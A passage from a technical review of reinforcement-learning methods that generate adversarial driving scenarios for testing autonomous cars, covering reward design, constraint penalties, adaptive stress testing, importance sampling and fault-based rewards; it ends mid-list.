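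Some gaps come from how Lu and colleagues wrote the rules. The rule for time sets only an upper limit, so it allows a jump from eight in the evening back to noon. The printed weather formulas confuse maximum and minimum. Taken literally, they set an upper limit on rain that is never less than 100% and a lower limit that is never more than 0%, so any change would pass. The program must have used something closer to the description in words, because Lu and colleagues did identify sudden weather changes as unrealistic.

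AVASTRA's only rule for time is that morning, noon and night must follow one another in order, so the agent can turn noon into night in a single six-second step. The DeepCollision crash in which midday became evening breaks DeepQTest's rules, but AVASTRA would allow it. Nguyen and colleagues have no rules for weather. They recognise that a soaked road without rain or fog would be unrealistic, but consider real weather patterns too complex to model for now.

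AVASTRA also does not account for lane layout. In one run, as the car approached a junction where it was going to turn, the agent added an oncoming vehicle in the neighbouring lane. The scene was possible, but a raised median separated the two lanes, so the vehicle posed little danger and the agent wasted a step.

Rules based on a place's typical weather can also be too strict. When a car drives into a fog bank or out of a tunnel, visibility changes by far more than 10 percentage points in an hour, although the weather in the city has not changed. A cloudburst can soak a dry road in minutes, but DeepQTest lets wetness rise by only 5 points in an hour.

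### Real faults in impossible scenes

An impossible scene can still expose a real fault. When midday turned into evening and the car hit the pedestrian, Apollo may have failed because the light changed so suddenly, a problem that would not matter on a real road. But it may also be bad at detecting pedestrians at night, which would be a serious fault.

A tester can tell these explanations apart by rerunning the scene with darkness from the start. If the car still hits the pedestrian, the sudden change was unnecessary and the fault is real. If the car stops, the crash probably depended on the sudden change. The same check works for fog. For a truck that appeared beside the car, the tester can have the truck drive up from a distance and see whether Apollo makes room for it. This kind of check is no use for an obstacle that overlaps the car, because no decision by Apollo could have prevented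 the collision.

DeepCollision's runs lasted two minutes at most, so repeating one for each of the 271 unrealistic collisions would take about nine hours of simulation, much less than training one agent. Lu and colleagues already have tools for recording and replaying scenarios, which they used to find out why DeepCollision's scenarios were unrealistic.

Apollo's behaviour varies between runs, so a tester would need to repeat the scenario several times, both with and without the impossible change, before concluding anything about a single crash.

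Some sudden appearances also resemble real events. A child who steps out from behind a parked van suddenly becomes visible to the driving system at close range. An obstacle that appears from nowhere a few metres ahead could test the same emergency response, but without a parked van as a cue to slow down. A better test would include the van and have the child walk out from behind it.

It therefore seems wasteful to discard every unrealistic collision and misleading to count them all as failures. But a tester would do better to stop the agent from producing most impossible scenes than to repair hundreds of them afterwards.

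### Forbidding a change or penalising it

The direct way to stop the agent from making an unrealistic change is to forbid it. In deep Q-learning, the program can exclude forbidden actions when it looks for the highest Q-value, both to choose the agent's next action and to calculate the training target. The agent then cannot take a forbidden action, however much reward it would earn.

AVASTRA avoids unrealistic obstacle placements by calculating each obstacle's position. The agent chooses an action, such as adding a large vehicle nearby, and a formula sets the distance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest 12 metres for a near obstacle and 50 for a far one, plus 3 metres for a large vehicle and a further amount that depends on the obstacle's speed. The reward includes no penalty for breaking rules.

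They tested the effect of these constraints by removing them from one version of the agent:

| AVASTRA | Collisions counted | Unavoidable collisions, excluded from the count |
|---|---|---|
| With constraints | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Without constraints | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The constraints doubled the number of useful collisions and halved the number of unavoidable ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks that realism and effectiveness go together, because the version without constraints placed obstacles at random distances, and many were too far away to matter. The experiment shows that sensible distances work better than random ones. It doesn't test what an agent would do if it could choose the distance freely, including putting obstacles right next to the car.

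Even with the constraints, about one collision in ten was unavoidable. The constraints control where an obstacle starts, but it can still drive into the side or back of the car afterwards.

The constrained agent's collision counts also stayed well above those of a random tester, averaging between 11.6 and 18.9 over the four roads, compared with 3.2 to 7.0. In one crash, a green truck moved into the lane between the car and a red truck. Both trucks stopped at a red light, and Apollo failed to brake in time for the green one. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to Apollo not recognising that the truck was there and had stopped.

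A ban creates a sharp boundary. In DeepQTest, a pedestrian can appear 8 metres from the car but not 7.9. The reward rises as the distance falls, which encourages the agent to place obstacles right at the limit, so many of its tests may depend on that number. A ban also works poorly for changes that are odd but possible.

The alternative is to allow the change and subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty must be large enough to outweigh what the agent gains. Suppose a crash earns 1 and ends the run, future rewards are not discounted, and breaking a rule costs a penalty λ. If an impossible change makes a crash certain, it is worth 1 − λ. If the best legal change leads to a crash with probability p, it is worth p. The agent breaks the rule whenever

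1 − λ > p

With a penalty of 0.5, the agent breaks the rule whenever its best legal option has less than a 50% chance of causing a crash. A better driving system lowers that chance, so the agent gains more by breaking the rule. A penalty that works well on a weak driving system could therefore fail on an improved version. In this simple case, a penalty above 1 solves the problem.

The right penalty is harder to find with other rewards. DeepQTest's TTC reward has no upper limit, so any fixed penalty may be too small. An impossible change that cuts TTC from 0.7 seconds to 0.007 raises the reward by 4.6, which would more than offset a penalty of 4.

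Results can also be sensitive to a single number in the reward. When Nguyen and colleagues set AVASTRA's reward for a crash to 1, the agent averaged 2.7 collisions. With a reward of 7.5 it averaged 13.4, and with 10 the average fell to 11.6. A penalty for unrealistic changes would add another number for the tester to tune.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm*, include such a penalty for violating constraints taken from vehicle records and test conditions. They work with Apollo on real Hongqi electric cars and propose using deep Q-learning to prepare simulated scenes for researchers to review. The penalty applies in each of the agent's three tasks: recreating conditions that make objects hard to perceive, exploring situations close to the safety margin, and reconstructing anomalies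 from real drives.

In addition to incurring a penalty, a violation ends the run in most of the tasks. The program keeps only scenes from runs that satisfied every constraint, so researchers never receive a scene that breaks a stated rule, even if the agent learned to accept the penalty.

Ending the run deters the agent only if it expected a positive total reward from the rest of the run. A reward like DeepQTest's subtracts 1 point for each quiet step, which adds up to −10 over an endless series of quiet steps at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that finds no way to endanger the car therefore does better by ending the run, even with a penalty of 5. Cheng and colleagues' rewards consist mostly of positive terms, so their agent is less likely to benefit from ending the run early.

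So far, they have tested only a reduced version. The agent adjusts the distance to an object, its visibility and its relative speed. Its reward is

0.25 × distance margin + 0.40 × partial occlusion + 0.25 × consistency with the record − 0.75 × constraint violation

If each positive term has a maximum of 1, as in the full tasks, and a violation also counts as 1, a step that breaks a constraint can still receive a reward of up to 0.15. A legal step with low scores on the other terms can receive less, so the penalty does not always make breaking a constraint the worse choice.

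After 2,000 training episodes, the agent reached at least one scene worth reviewing in 99.83% of test episodes, compared with 5.17% for random choices. A scene counted as worth reviewing if the three quantities lay within set ranges and it broke no constraint. The difference is large, but the task was easy because the agent could move all three quantities towards the required ranges step by step.

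The test does not show how well the penalty worked. An episode of up to 18 steps counted as a success if it contained one suitable scene, whatever happened in the others. Cheng and colleagues also did not compare the penalty with a ban or with no penalty. Their agent was not trying to cause crashes, so it had less incentive than DeepCollision's agent to create impossible scenes.

A ban works better than a penalty for clearly impossible changes, such as a truck overlapping the car. It needs no tuning, and the agent wastes no simulation time on changes the tester would throw away. A penalty is more useful where realism is a matter of degree, because it can grow as a scene becomes less plausible. The tester needs some measure of how likely the scene is to set the penalty.

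## Rewards that count how likely a crash is

A ban only separates allowed scenes from forbidden ones, while a likelihood estimates how often each scene would happen. For example, a pedestrian who stops halfway across the road and walks towards an approaching car is improbable but possible. Banning this behaviour would remove a test that might matter, but without a ban, the reward does not favour a pedestrian who simply keeps walking. If the reward includes a likelihood, the agent can still use the strange pedestrian, but it earns less for doing so, depending on how rarely people behave like that.

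### Where the probabilities come from

A probability model of traffic gives the probability of everything the other road users might do next in a given situation. For example, a driver with a clear road ahead might keep a steady speed with probability 0.9, slow slightly with probability 0.09, change lanes with probability 0.0099 and brake hard with probability 0.0001. A simulator that draws from these numbers at every step produces ordinary traffic. The probability of a whole run is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each later choice:

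P(run) = P(s₀) × P(u₀ | s₀) × P(u₁ | s₁) × …

Here sₖ is the traffic situation at step k and uₖ is what the other road users do in it.

Experts can set the probabilities by hand, or researchers can estimate them from recordings of real driving. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used recordings from a University of Michigan project that covered 175,000 miles in ordinary vehicles and 650,000 in heavy trucks. They selected about three million moments at motorway speeds and counted how often drivers in each situation took each action.

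### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing uses such a model to look for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to software that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. The agent controls disturbances, which can be anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's movements or an error in a sensor reading. Its reward has three cases:

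- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d, if the run ends without one, where d measures how far the system was from failing
- log p(x | s) at every other step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s

The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so each disturbance lowers the agent's total reward, and rarer disturbances lower it more. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the run with the highest total reward among those that end in a failure is also the most probable.

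Suppose one crash needs three disturbances, each with probability 0.05, and another needs a single disturbance with probability 0.001. If the runs are otherwise equally likely, they score

3 × ln 0.05 = −8.99 and ln 0.001 = −6.91

The second crash is the likelier one, by a factor of eight (0.001 against 0.000125), even though it involves the strangest single event.

This only works if the agent doesn't discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for a disturbance on the twentieth step would be 14% of the penalty for the same disturbance on the first, so the agent could delay its most extreme disturbances until the end. Lee and colleagues therefore set the discount factor to 1.

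The penalty for not finding a failure must also be large. If R_E is 0, an undisturbed run in which the car passes 5 metres from a pedestrian scores −5, which is higher than the score of either crash in the example, so the agent would learn to produce the miss instead of a crash.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. In their simulation, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour on a two-lane road with no other traffic. At each step, the agent sets the acceleration of one or two pedestrians and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The pedestrian model is a bell curve centred on zero acceleration and zero measurement error, with widths set by hand.

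The agent's reward is

- 0 for a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian) if the run ends without one
- −log(1 + M) at every other step

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action lies from the expected one relative to the normal spread. The penalty for missing is so large that any crash the agent can realistically produce scores higher than any miss. The term for the distance between the pedestrian and the car helps early in training by leading the agent to move the pedestrian closer to the car.

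Koren and colleagues compared two ways of finding the best disturbances. The first, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible sequences and explores the promising branches. The second, a deep reinforcement learning agent, uses a neural network that outputs actions directly, which deep Q-learning does not do.

| Starting position | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
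|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the road | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, further back | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found crashes with better scores in all three cases. Its advantage in speed is less clear, because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average number of steps in a tree search by 100 to account for the repetitions needed for confidence in the result. A single search needed about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps to find a collision in the three cases. This was much faster than deep learning with the pedestrian further back, but about 6 and 16 times slower in the other two cases.

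The reward also only approximates a log-likelihood. Under a bell curve, the log-likelihood of an action falls by M²/2, whereas this reward falls by log(1 + M). Both rank single actions in the same order, but they can rank sequences differently. Suppose one sequence has a single violent swerve with M = 8 and another has four milder swerves with M = 2 each, with no disturbance at the other steps. The reward falls by 2.2 for the violent swerve and 4.4 for the four mild ones, so the violent swerve scores higher. The log-likelihood falls by 32 and 8, which makes the four mild swerves about 26 billion times more likely. An agent with this reward may therefore concentrate its disturbances in a few abrupt moves when spreading them out is more likely under the model.

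The crash with a score of −1.7 is the most useful of the three. Because the pedestrian started further back, the crash needed almost no disturbance, and the car hit someone who just kept walking. The driving software ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, which left it very little time to respond. Koren and colleagues suggest making it account for pedestrians beyond the kerb.

In the other two cases, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the collision. The most likely crash can still be one that the driving system had no fair chance of avoiding, and a likelihood term does not separate such crashes from avoidable ones.

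The early method also had to start over whenever the initial position changed. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* that this wastes what the agent has learned from similar positions, and they present a revised version that avoids this waste.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that the most likely failure is also useful as a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. The bound applies to each failure separately. If the most likely one has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 others could each have a probability of one in ten million, and together they would be a thousand times as likely as the first. The agent might also have missed the most likely failure, because the search can get stuck on a solution that is only better than its neighbours.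 A tester needs a different method to find out how often a car would crash.

### An agent that only wants crashes

The method starts with an agent that causes crashes often enough to study. Sun and colleagues trained one with deep Q-learning on a simulated motorway. The agent controls the vehicle nearest to the tested car and chooses among 33 actions. Its reward is 1 when another vehicle crashes into the tested car, −1 when the other vehicles crash into each other, and 0 otherwise. Future rewards are not discounted.

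In ordinary simulated traffic, about one run in a million ended in a crash. After four days of training, the agent caused a crash in 28.6% of runs. Sun and colleagues describe this as about three million times more crashes, but the rates they report differ by a factor of about 290,000. Against a different driving system, one trained by reinforcement learning, the agent still caused a crash in about 10% of runs.

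In most of the crashes, the tested car was driving straight ahead and another vehicle drove into it. Sun and colleagues then restricted the agent to actions that recorded drivers had taken in the same situation. The main kinds of crash that remained were sudden cut-ins and cases where both vehicles moved into the same lane at once. The second kind showed that the tested car was poor at avoiding collisions from the side while changing lanes.

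This restriction makes likelihood a constraint again, because the agent is penalized no more for an action that a driver took once in the recordings than for one that drivers take half the time. A run can therefore be absurd even though each of its steps is possible. For example, ten consecutive actions that each have a probability of one in a thousand have a joint probability of 10⁻³⁰.

### Turning staged crashes into a crash rate

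A crash rate of 28.6% says nothing about how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. Importance sampling can correct for the agent's interference by giving each crash a weight:

W = P(run in natural traffic) / P(run under the agent)

Suppose drivers cut in sharply at a certain point once in every 1,000 passes, and the agent makes them do it half the time. In 1,000 runs there are 500 cut-ins, and the car crashes in 100 of them. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated natural crash rate is

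100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002

or one crash in 5,000 passes. Observing the same 100 crashes in natural traffic would take about half a million runs.

The agent must have some chance of producing every crash that natural traffic can produce. Deep Q-learning is badly suited to this because a trained agent always takes the action with the highest value. Every other action has zero probability, so the estimate leaves out any crash that requires one.

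Even if the agent makes some choices at random, the weights can still become very large. If 10% of choices are random among 33 actions, each of the less favoured actions has a probability of about 0.003. If drivers would normally take one of them with probability 0.9, that step multiplies the weight by about 300. Two such steps multiply it by about 90,000, so a single crash could outweigh all the others.

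### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to make this estimate precise. The vehicles around the tested car behave naturally almost all the time, but at selected moments a selected vehicle makes an adversarial move with a probability that the agent has learned. At all other steps, the agent's probability equals the natural one, so those steps leave the weights unchanged.

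The reward at the end of a run is

r = −(1 if the car crashed, otherwise 0) × W_π × W_b

W_π is the crash's weight under the policy being trained, and W_b is its weight under a second, fixed policy that generates the training runs. Penalizing crashes trains the agent to cause them. The agent cannot avoid the penalty by avoiding crashes, because the fixed policy decides what happens in the training runs. It can only reduce the penalty by making those crashes more probable under its own policy, which lowers W_π. The reduction is largest for crashes that are common in natural traffic.

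Feng and colleagues derived the formula from the variance of the crash-rate estimate, so a higher reward means a more precise estimate. In theory, a perfect agent would cause a crash in every run and produce the different kinds of crash in their natural proportions. But an agent rewarded only for crashes tends to cause whichever kind is easiest, and adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely crash.

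The learning is called "dense" because the program removes moments without danger from the training data. These make up most of traffic and teach the agent nothing about crashes. The program then joins up the dangerous moments that remain, so that the final reward passes directly between them. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained two agents to cause crashes by controlling the eight nearest vehicles, with a reward of 20 for a crash. The agent trained on all the data made no progress, while the one trained after the program had dropped 99.3% of the steps learned to raise the crash rate.

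They then compared how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Test | Natural traffic | With the trained agent | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Motorway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
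| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The real car was a Lincoln that ran Autoware, the open driving stack. It drove on a test track while the software showed it virtual vehicles, so Feng and colleagues could test it without putting other drivers at risk.

On the 400-metre motorway, the crash rate rose about 20,000-fold, from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ in natural traffic to 3.21 × 10⁻³ with the agent. The number of tests fell by a factor of only 2,100, so counting crashes alone would have exaggerated the benefit almost tenfold. The agent's estimate needed about 290 crashes, compared with about 30 for the natural estimate, because crashes with unequal weights carry less information than crashes that all count the same.

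Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the result from simulated natural traffic. Whether they also match results on real roads depends on the traffic model.

### When the traffic model is wrong

The model is likely to be least reliable for rare behaviour, which is what the tester needs it for. If an action never appears in three million records, a statistician can conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about once in a million. Crashes in natural traffic are rare too, so they may well depend on behaviour that the recordings hardly contain.

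Hand-set models have the same weakness. Under a bell curve, a swerve ten standard deviations from the average is about 2 × 10⁻²² times as likely as no swerve. If the true spread is twice as wide, the same swerve is only five standard deviations out, and its relative likelihood is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is higher by a factor of about 10¹⁶.

According to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, popular simulators typically move other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded journeys. The rules reproduce overall traffic flow but are poor at reproducing the full range of individual behaviour, including the unusual behaviour that leads to crashes.

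This objection matters much more for an estimated crash rate than for a ranking of crashes. If every spread in a bell-curve model is too narrow by the same factor, all the log-likelihoods are wrong in the same proportion, and crashes from runs of equal length keep their order. But the order can change if the model misjudges one kind of disturbance relative to another, for instance by making sensor errors too rare compared with sudden swerves.

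A tester can also check how much the estimated crash rate depends on the traffic model. The agent's own probabilities are known, so a new traffic model changes only the numerator of each weight. The tester can then recalculate the crash rate from the recorded runs without new simulations. If a small change in the model moves the estimate by a factor of a hundred, the tester should not quote the original figure.

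### Choosing how much likelihood counts

Designers who combine likelihood with another factor in a reward must decide how much each should count. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), for example, modifies the usual reward so that both the severity and the likelihood of a failure guide the search.

Suppose the reward for a crash is its severity plus w times the natural log of its probability. A minor scrape has a severity of 10 and a probability of 0.1, and a serious crash has a severity of 20 and a probability of one in a million. With w = 0.5, the scrape scores 8.8 and the serious crash 13.1. With w = 1, they score 7.7 and 6.2. Changing w alone therefore reverses which crash earns the agent more reward.

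Standard adaptive stress testing largely avoids the problem because it requires a failure first and compares likelihoods only among failures. The penalty for not finding a failure only has to be large enough. Dense reinforcement learning has no such weight to choose, since its reward follows from the variance of the estimate.

A tester who cares about severity could multiply it by the crash's probability instead of adding the logarithm of that probability. This gives the expected harm, which is 1 for the scrape and 0.00002 for the serious crash. The severity scale is still a matter of judgement, but the tester doesn't also have to defend an arbitrary value of w.

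### Weather and objects that appear from nowhere

DeepQTest's agent would need a probability for each of its 142 actions in every kind of situation. Recorded driving can supply some of these, such as how often a vehicle changes lanes. The probability that a traffic cone is standing eight metres ahead is harder to estimate, and cones don't suddenly appear on real roads. A sensible model would give that sudden appearance a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the agent would never choose it. The tester would have to replace the action with something that happens on roads, such as a cone that was there before the car arrived.

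Feng and colleagues mostly limited their study to moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and they suggest adding weather by collecting large amounts of natural data. Weather records already show how common fog or heavy rain is, but a reward based on likelihood can easily misuse these figures. If a place is foggy 2% of the time and the reward calculation multiplies by that probability at each of ten steps, the fog appears to have a probability of 0.02¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷. The true probability is far higher, because fog present at one step is almost certain to be there three seconds later.

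The same mistake can occur when modelling people. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different time steps are independent once the state is known. A pedestrian looking at a phone may drift towards the traffic for the whole crossing, and a model that treats each movement as independent will give this far too low a probability. One remedy is to sample a lasting condition, such as distraction, once at the start of the run and include it in the state. The model can then give the probability of each movement for a distracted pedestrian.

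It may be simpler to take the choice of weather away from the agent, as DeepQTest does. The tester can then estimate a crash rate for each kind of weather and average the rates, weighting each by how common that weather is. If the car crashes once in 100,000 foggy journeys, and 2% of all journeys are foggy, then a crash in fog happens about once in five million journeys.

### Setting the level of aggression

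A tester without a reliable traffic model can still control how aggressive the agent is. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, trained an agent that drives one vehicle near the tested car and can slow down, cruise or speed up. An angle α between 0 and 90 degrees sets the intensity, and the agent receives it as part of its observation. The reward is

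sin α × (obstructing the tested car) + cos α × (driving efficiently) + a penalty term + a collision term

Obstruction includes blocking the car's path, braking hard close to it and making it slow down. A collision counts as −1 at an angle of 27 degrees or less and +1 at any larger angle, so the reward jumps at 27 degrees even though the angle can change smoothly.

Guo and colleagues tested three driving systems at five intensities. The share of tests that ended in a collision was:

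| Driving system | 9° | 27° | 45° | 63° | 81° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2% | 0% | 28% | 96% | 98% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% | 96% |
| The same, with memory | 30% | 24% | 32% | 98% | 98% |

The two highest settings are of little use for comparing these systems, since all of them crash almost every time. The mildest settings are more informative. Even when the other vehicle mostly doesn't interfere, the system with memory crashes in about a quarter of tests or more, while the other two systems hardly crash at all.

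The reward has no likelihood term, so the intensity doesn't measure how common the agent's driving would be in real traffic. A given intensity doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger either. A setting of 45 degrees made the reinforcement-learning system crash in 44% of tests here, but in 96% in a separate comparison at a junction without signals. A tester could relate the scale to real driving by measuring how often recorded drivers brake as hard or leave as little room as the agent does at each setting.

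### Learning what is plausible from recordings

Counting actions in recordings works when there are few kinds of situation. In busier traffic, most situations occur only once, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Rahmani and colleagues describe how researchers do this with behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. A neural network learns from recordings to predict what the driver did in each situation.

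A network that predicts actions from a finite list is usually trained with cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the actions the drivers took. The trained network therefore outputs a probability for each action, and a configuration agent could use the logarithm of that probability directly as a reward term. A network that predicts a continuous quantity, such as acceleration, by minimising the squared error gives only an average response. A tester would then have to assume how widely responses spread around that average, which brings back the problem of the bell curve.

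A network that predicts recorded driving well may still give inaccurate probabilities for an adversarial agent's behaviour. Most recordings show drivers in ordinary traffic, while the agent creates situations that drivers seldom meet. Rahmani and colleagues list validity under this kind of intervention among the requirements that earlier surveys of the field did not fully address. Until researchers have tested the networks in such situations, a low probability could mean either that the behaviour is rare or that the training data included too few similar situations for a reliable estimate.

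## Which crashes are worth finding: avoidability, fault and variety

Engineers may learn little from a crash even if it could happen on a real road. In the experiment where Cho and Behl's agent learned to reverse a car into Apollo, Apollo first detected the car stopped in its path. The car then moved out of the way, so Apollo labelled it "Ignore" and drove on. When Apollo was right behind it, the car reversed into Apollo, which detected the reversing too late.

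Cho and Behl conclude that automated cars are potentially vulnerable to unexpected situations. This is true, but a developer also needs to know what to change. The developer could make Apollo stay further away from vehicles that have just cleared its path, but it might then hesitate beside every parked car. The developer could instead have Apollo keep tracking the vehicles that cleared its path as possible obstacles, which sounds like a real improvement. A third option is to decide that hardly anyone drives like this and change nothing.

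Avoidability, fault and informativeness are separate properties of a crash. A crash is avoidable if some way of controlling the car could have prevented it. The driving system is at fault if it broke a rule or neglected a duty. The crash is informative if it points to a defect that engineers could repair.

The reversing crash was probably avoidable, since Apollo could have stopped further back. The other driver was mostly at fault, but the crash may still be informative because the "Ignore" label suggests that Apollo dismisses obstacles that are close enough to matter.

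Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 8 metres ahead of a car moving at 12 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² cannot prevent the crash, but a car that had already slowed to 9 m/s would stop in less than 7 metres. Whether the crash was avoidable therefore depends on how early the tester assumes the car could have acted. Fault depends on whether the pedestrian had right of way. The crash is informative if the car had detected the pedestrian at the kerb but did not respond, like the software that Koren and colleagues tested, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road.

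### Testing whether a crash was avoidable

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate crash scenarios, has a simple test of avoidability. It looks at the last two seconds before the impact. The crash counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side, or more clear road ahead than

d = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5

Here v is the car's speed in m/s, 6.5 m/s² is the assumed braking, and 1.5 metres is a safety margin. At 12 m/s, d is 12.6 metres.

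This test counts too many crashes as avoidable. When the pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead and the car brakes weakly or not at all, the impact comes less than a second later. The road ahead was clear two seconds before the impact, so the test counts the crash as avoidable even though the car had nothing to brake for yet. It also counts a crash as avoidable when another vehicle hits the car from behind on an otherwise empty road, although braking would have made that crash worse. *Teach-to-Crash* therefore treats the result as only weak evidence of a flaw that engineers could correct.

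Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* that existing studies lack a principled way to separate conditions in which a collision is avoidable from those in which it is not. They propose benchmarks that formally make this distinction.

*Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) defines a collision as avoidable if the same driving system would not have crashed with a different configuration. The method searches for a scenario in which the car crashes and for alternative weights in its path planner that prevent the crash. Such weights typically set the importance of distance from obstacles relative to, say, comfort or progress. If the search succeeds, the alternative weights give the developer a first suggestion of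 what to change.

One way to find avoidable crashes is to find a crash first and then look for weights that prevent it. Calò and colleagues compared this with searching for both at once, and the combined search found more avoidable collisions, even in cases where the sequential search found none. A search that only looks for danger tends to find the most severe collisions, and there may be no weights that prevent those. A configuration agent rewarded for collisions has the same problem.

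Weights that prevent one crash may not prevent others, as a poster from NII (2020), a Japanese research institute involved in this work, points out. For example, weights that keep Apollo well back from stopped vehicles might prevent the reversing crash but make Apollo swerve around parked cars into oncoming traffic. The researchers' next method therefore looks for several scenarios and a single set of new weights together. If w₀ stands for the original weights and w for the new ones, it tries to make the differences

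danger(sᵢ, w₀) − danger(sᵢ, w)

as large as possible across the scenarios sᵢ, while changing the weights as little as possible.

A configuration agent could use the same difference as its reward. The program would replay each crash several times with a second configuration of the driving system and reward the agent only if the car no longer crashed. This method would miss some fixable defects. If the car hit a pedestrian because its cameras failed to detect them, changing the planner's weights might not prevent the crash, although better perception would.

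### Rewarding crashes that are the car's fault

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, assigns blame by means of safe distances. If every road user followed the rules, there would in theory be no collisions. For a car that follows another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative. The rear car drives at v₁ and the front car at v₂. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes only at the gentle rate b, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B.

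Suppose the rear car drives at 12 m/s and the front car at 8 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of half a second, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 6 + 0.25 + 21.1 − 4, or about 23 metres.

A situation is dangerous once the vehicles are too close both along the road and sideways, and each driver must then respond properly. The rear driver, for instance, must brake at a rate of at least b once the response time has passed. A driver who fails to respond properly is to blame if a crash follows, but being too close does not by itself make a driver responsible.

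When two vehicles move towards each other, both must brake, so the driver who reversed into Apollo was at fault. Apollo noticed the movement late, and it was also at fault if it took longer than the response time ρ to start braking. The tester chooses ρ, so the verdict depends partly on that choice.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, built these rules into a reward. They wanted to correct two weaknesses of adaptive stress testing, which tended to find crashes the car could not avoid and to find the same kind repeatedly. Their program calculates f, the share of time steps in which the car responded improperly, and accepts a crash only if f is above a threshold. The reward resembles the one Koren and colleagues used, except that f replaces the distance between the pedestrian and the car, so a run that ends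 without an accepted crash earns −10,000 − 1,000 × f.

The sign of f in the printed formula seems to be wrong. In a run without an accepted crash, the agent gets −10,000 if the car behaved perfectly and −10,200 if it responded improperly a fifth of the time. Corso and colleagues assume that improper responses make a crash more likely, so they presumably meant to penalize the agent less in the second case.

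They tested a simple car-following program at a pedestrian crossing and sampled 1,000 runs for each reward. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most crashes. In one such crash, the car slowed down, but the pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every crash, and in most of them it did so more than a quarter of the time.

In one of these crashes, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. Corso and colleagues attribute this to sensor noise, which the agent controls. The car was at fault under the rules, but its planner may have responded correctly to false measurements. The crash is therefore informative only if real sensors could produce similar errors.

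The verdict also depends on the other numbers in the formula. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero and used the same value for gentle and hard braking. With these settings, the safe distance between two cars travelling at the same speed is zero at any speed. This made no difference in a test with one car and one pedestrian, but a tester using them on a motorway would never blame a car for tailgating at a constant speed.

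A crash that someone else starts can also be a good test. In *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe how the robotaxi company Waymo tests its cars in conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive manoeuvres. RSS itself requires drivers to avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another, even if they have to break other rules. An agent rewarded only for crashes in which the tested car breaks the distance rules would get no reward for finding failures to avoid crashes that others start.

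### Making the adversary drive well

Another way to get fairer crashes is to reward the attacking vehicle for driving well. In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella trained a deep Q-learning agent to drive the vehicle in front of the tested car on a two-lane highway. At each step, it receives the sum of two rewards. One is for driving quality and ranges from 0 to 1, with four fifths of it for speed and one fifth for staying in the right-hand lane. The other is adversarial and depends on how the two vehicles are moving:

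- if the adversary is pulling away, −Δv − 0.01, where Δv is the difference in speed
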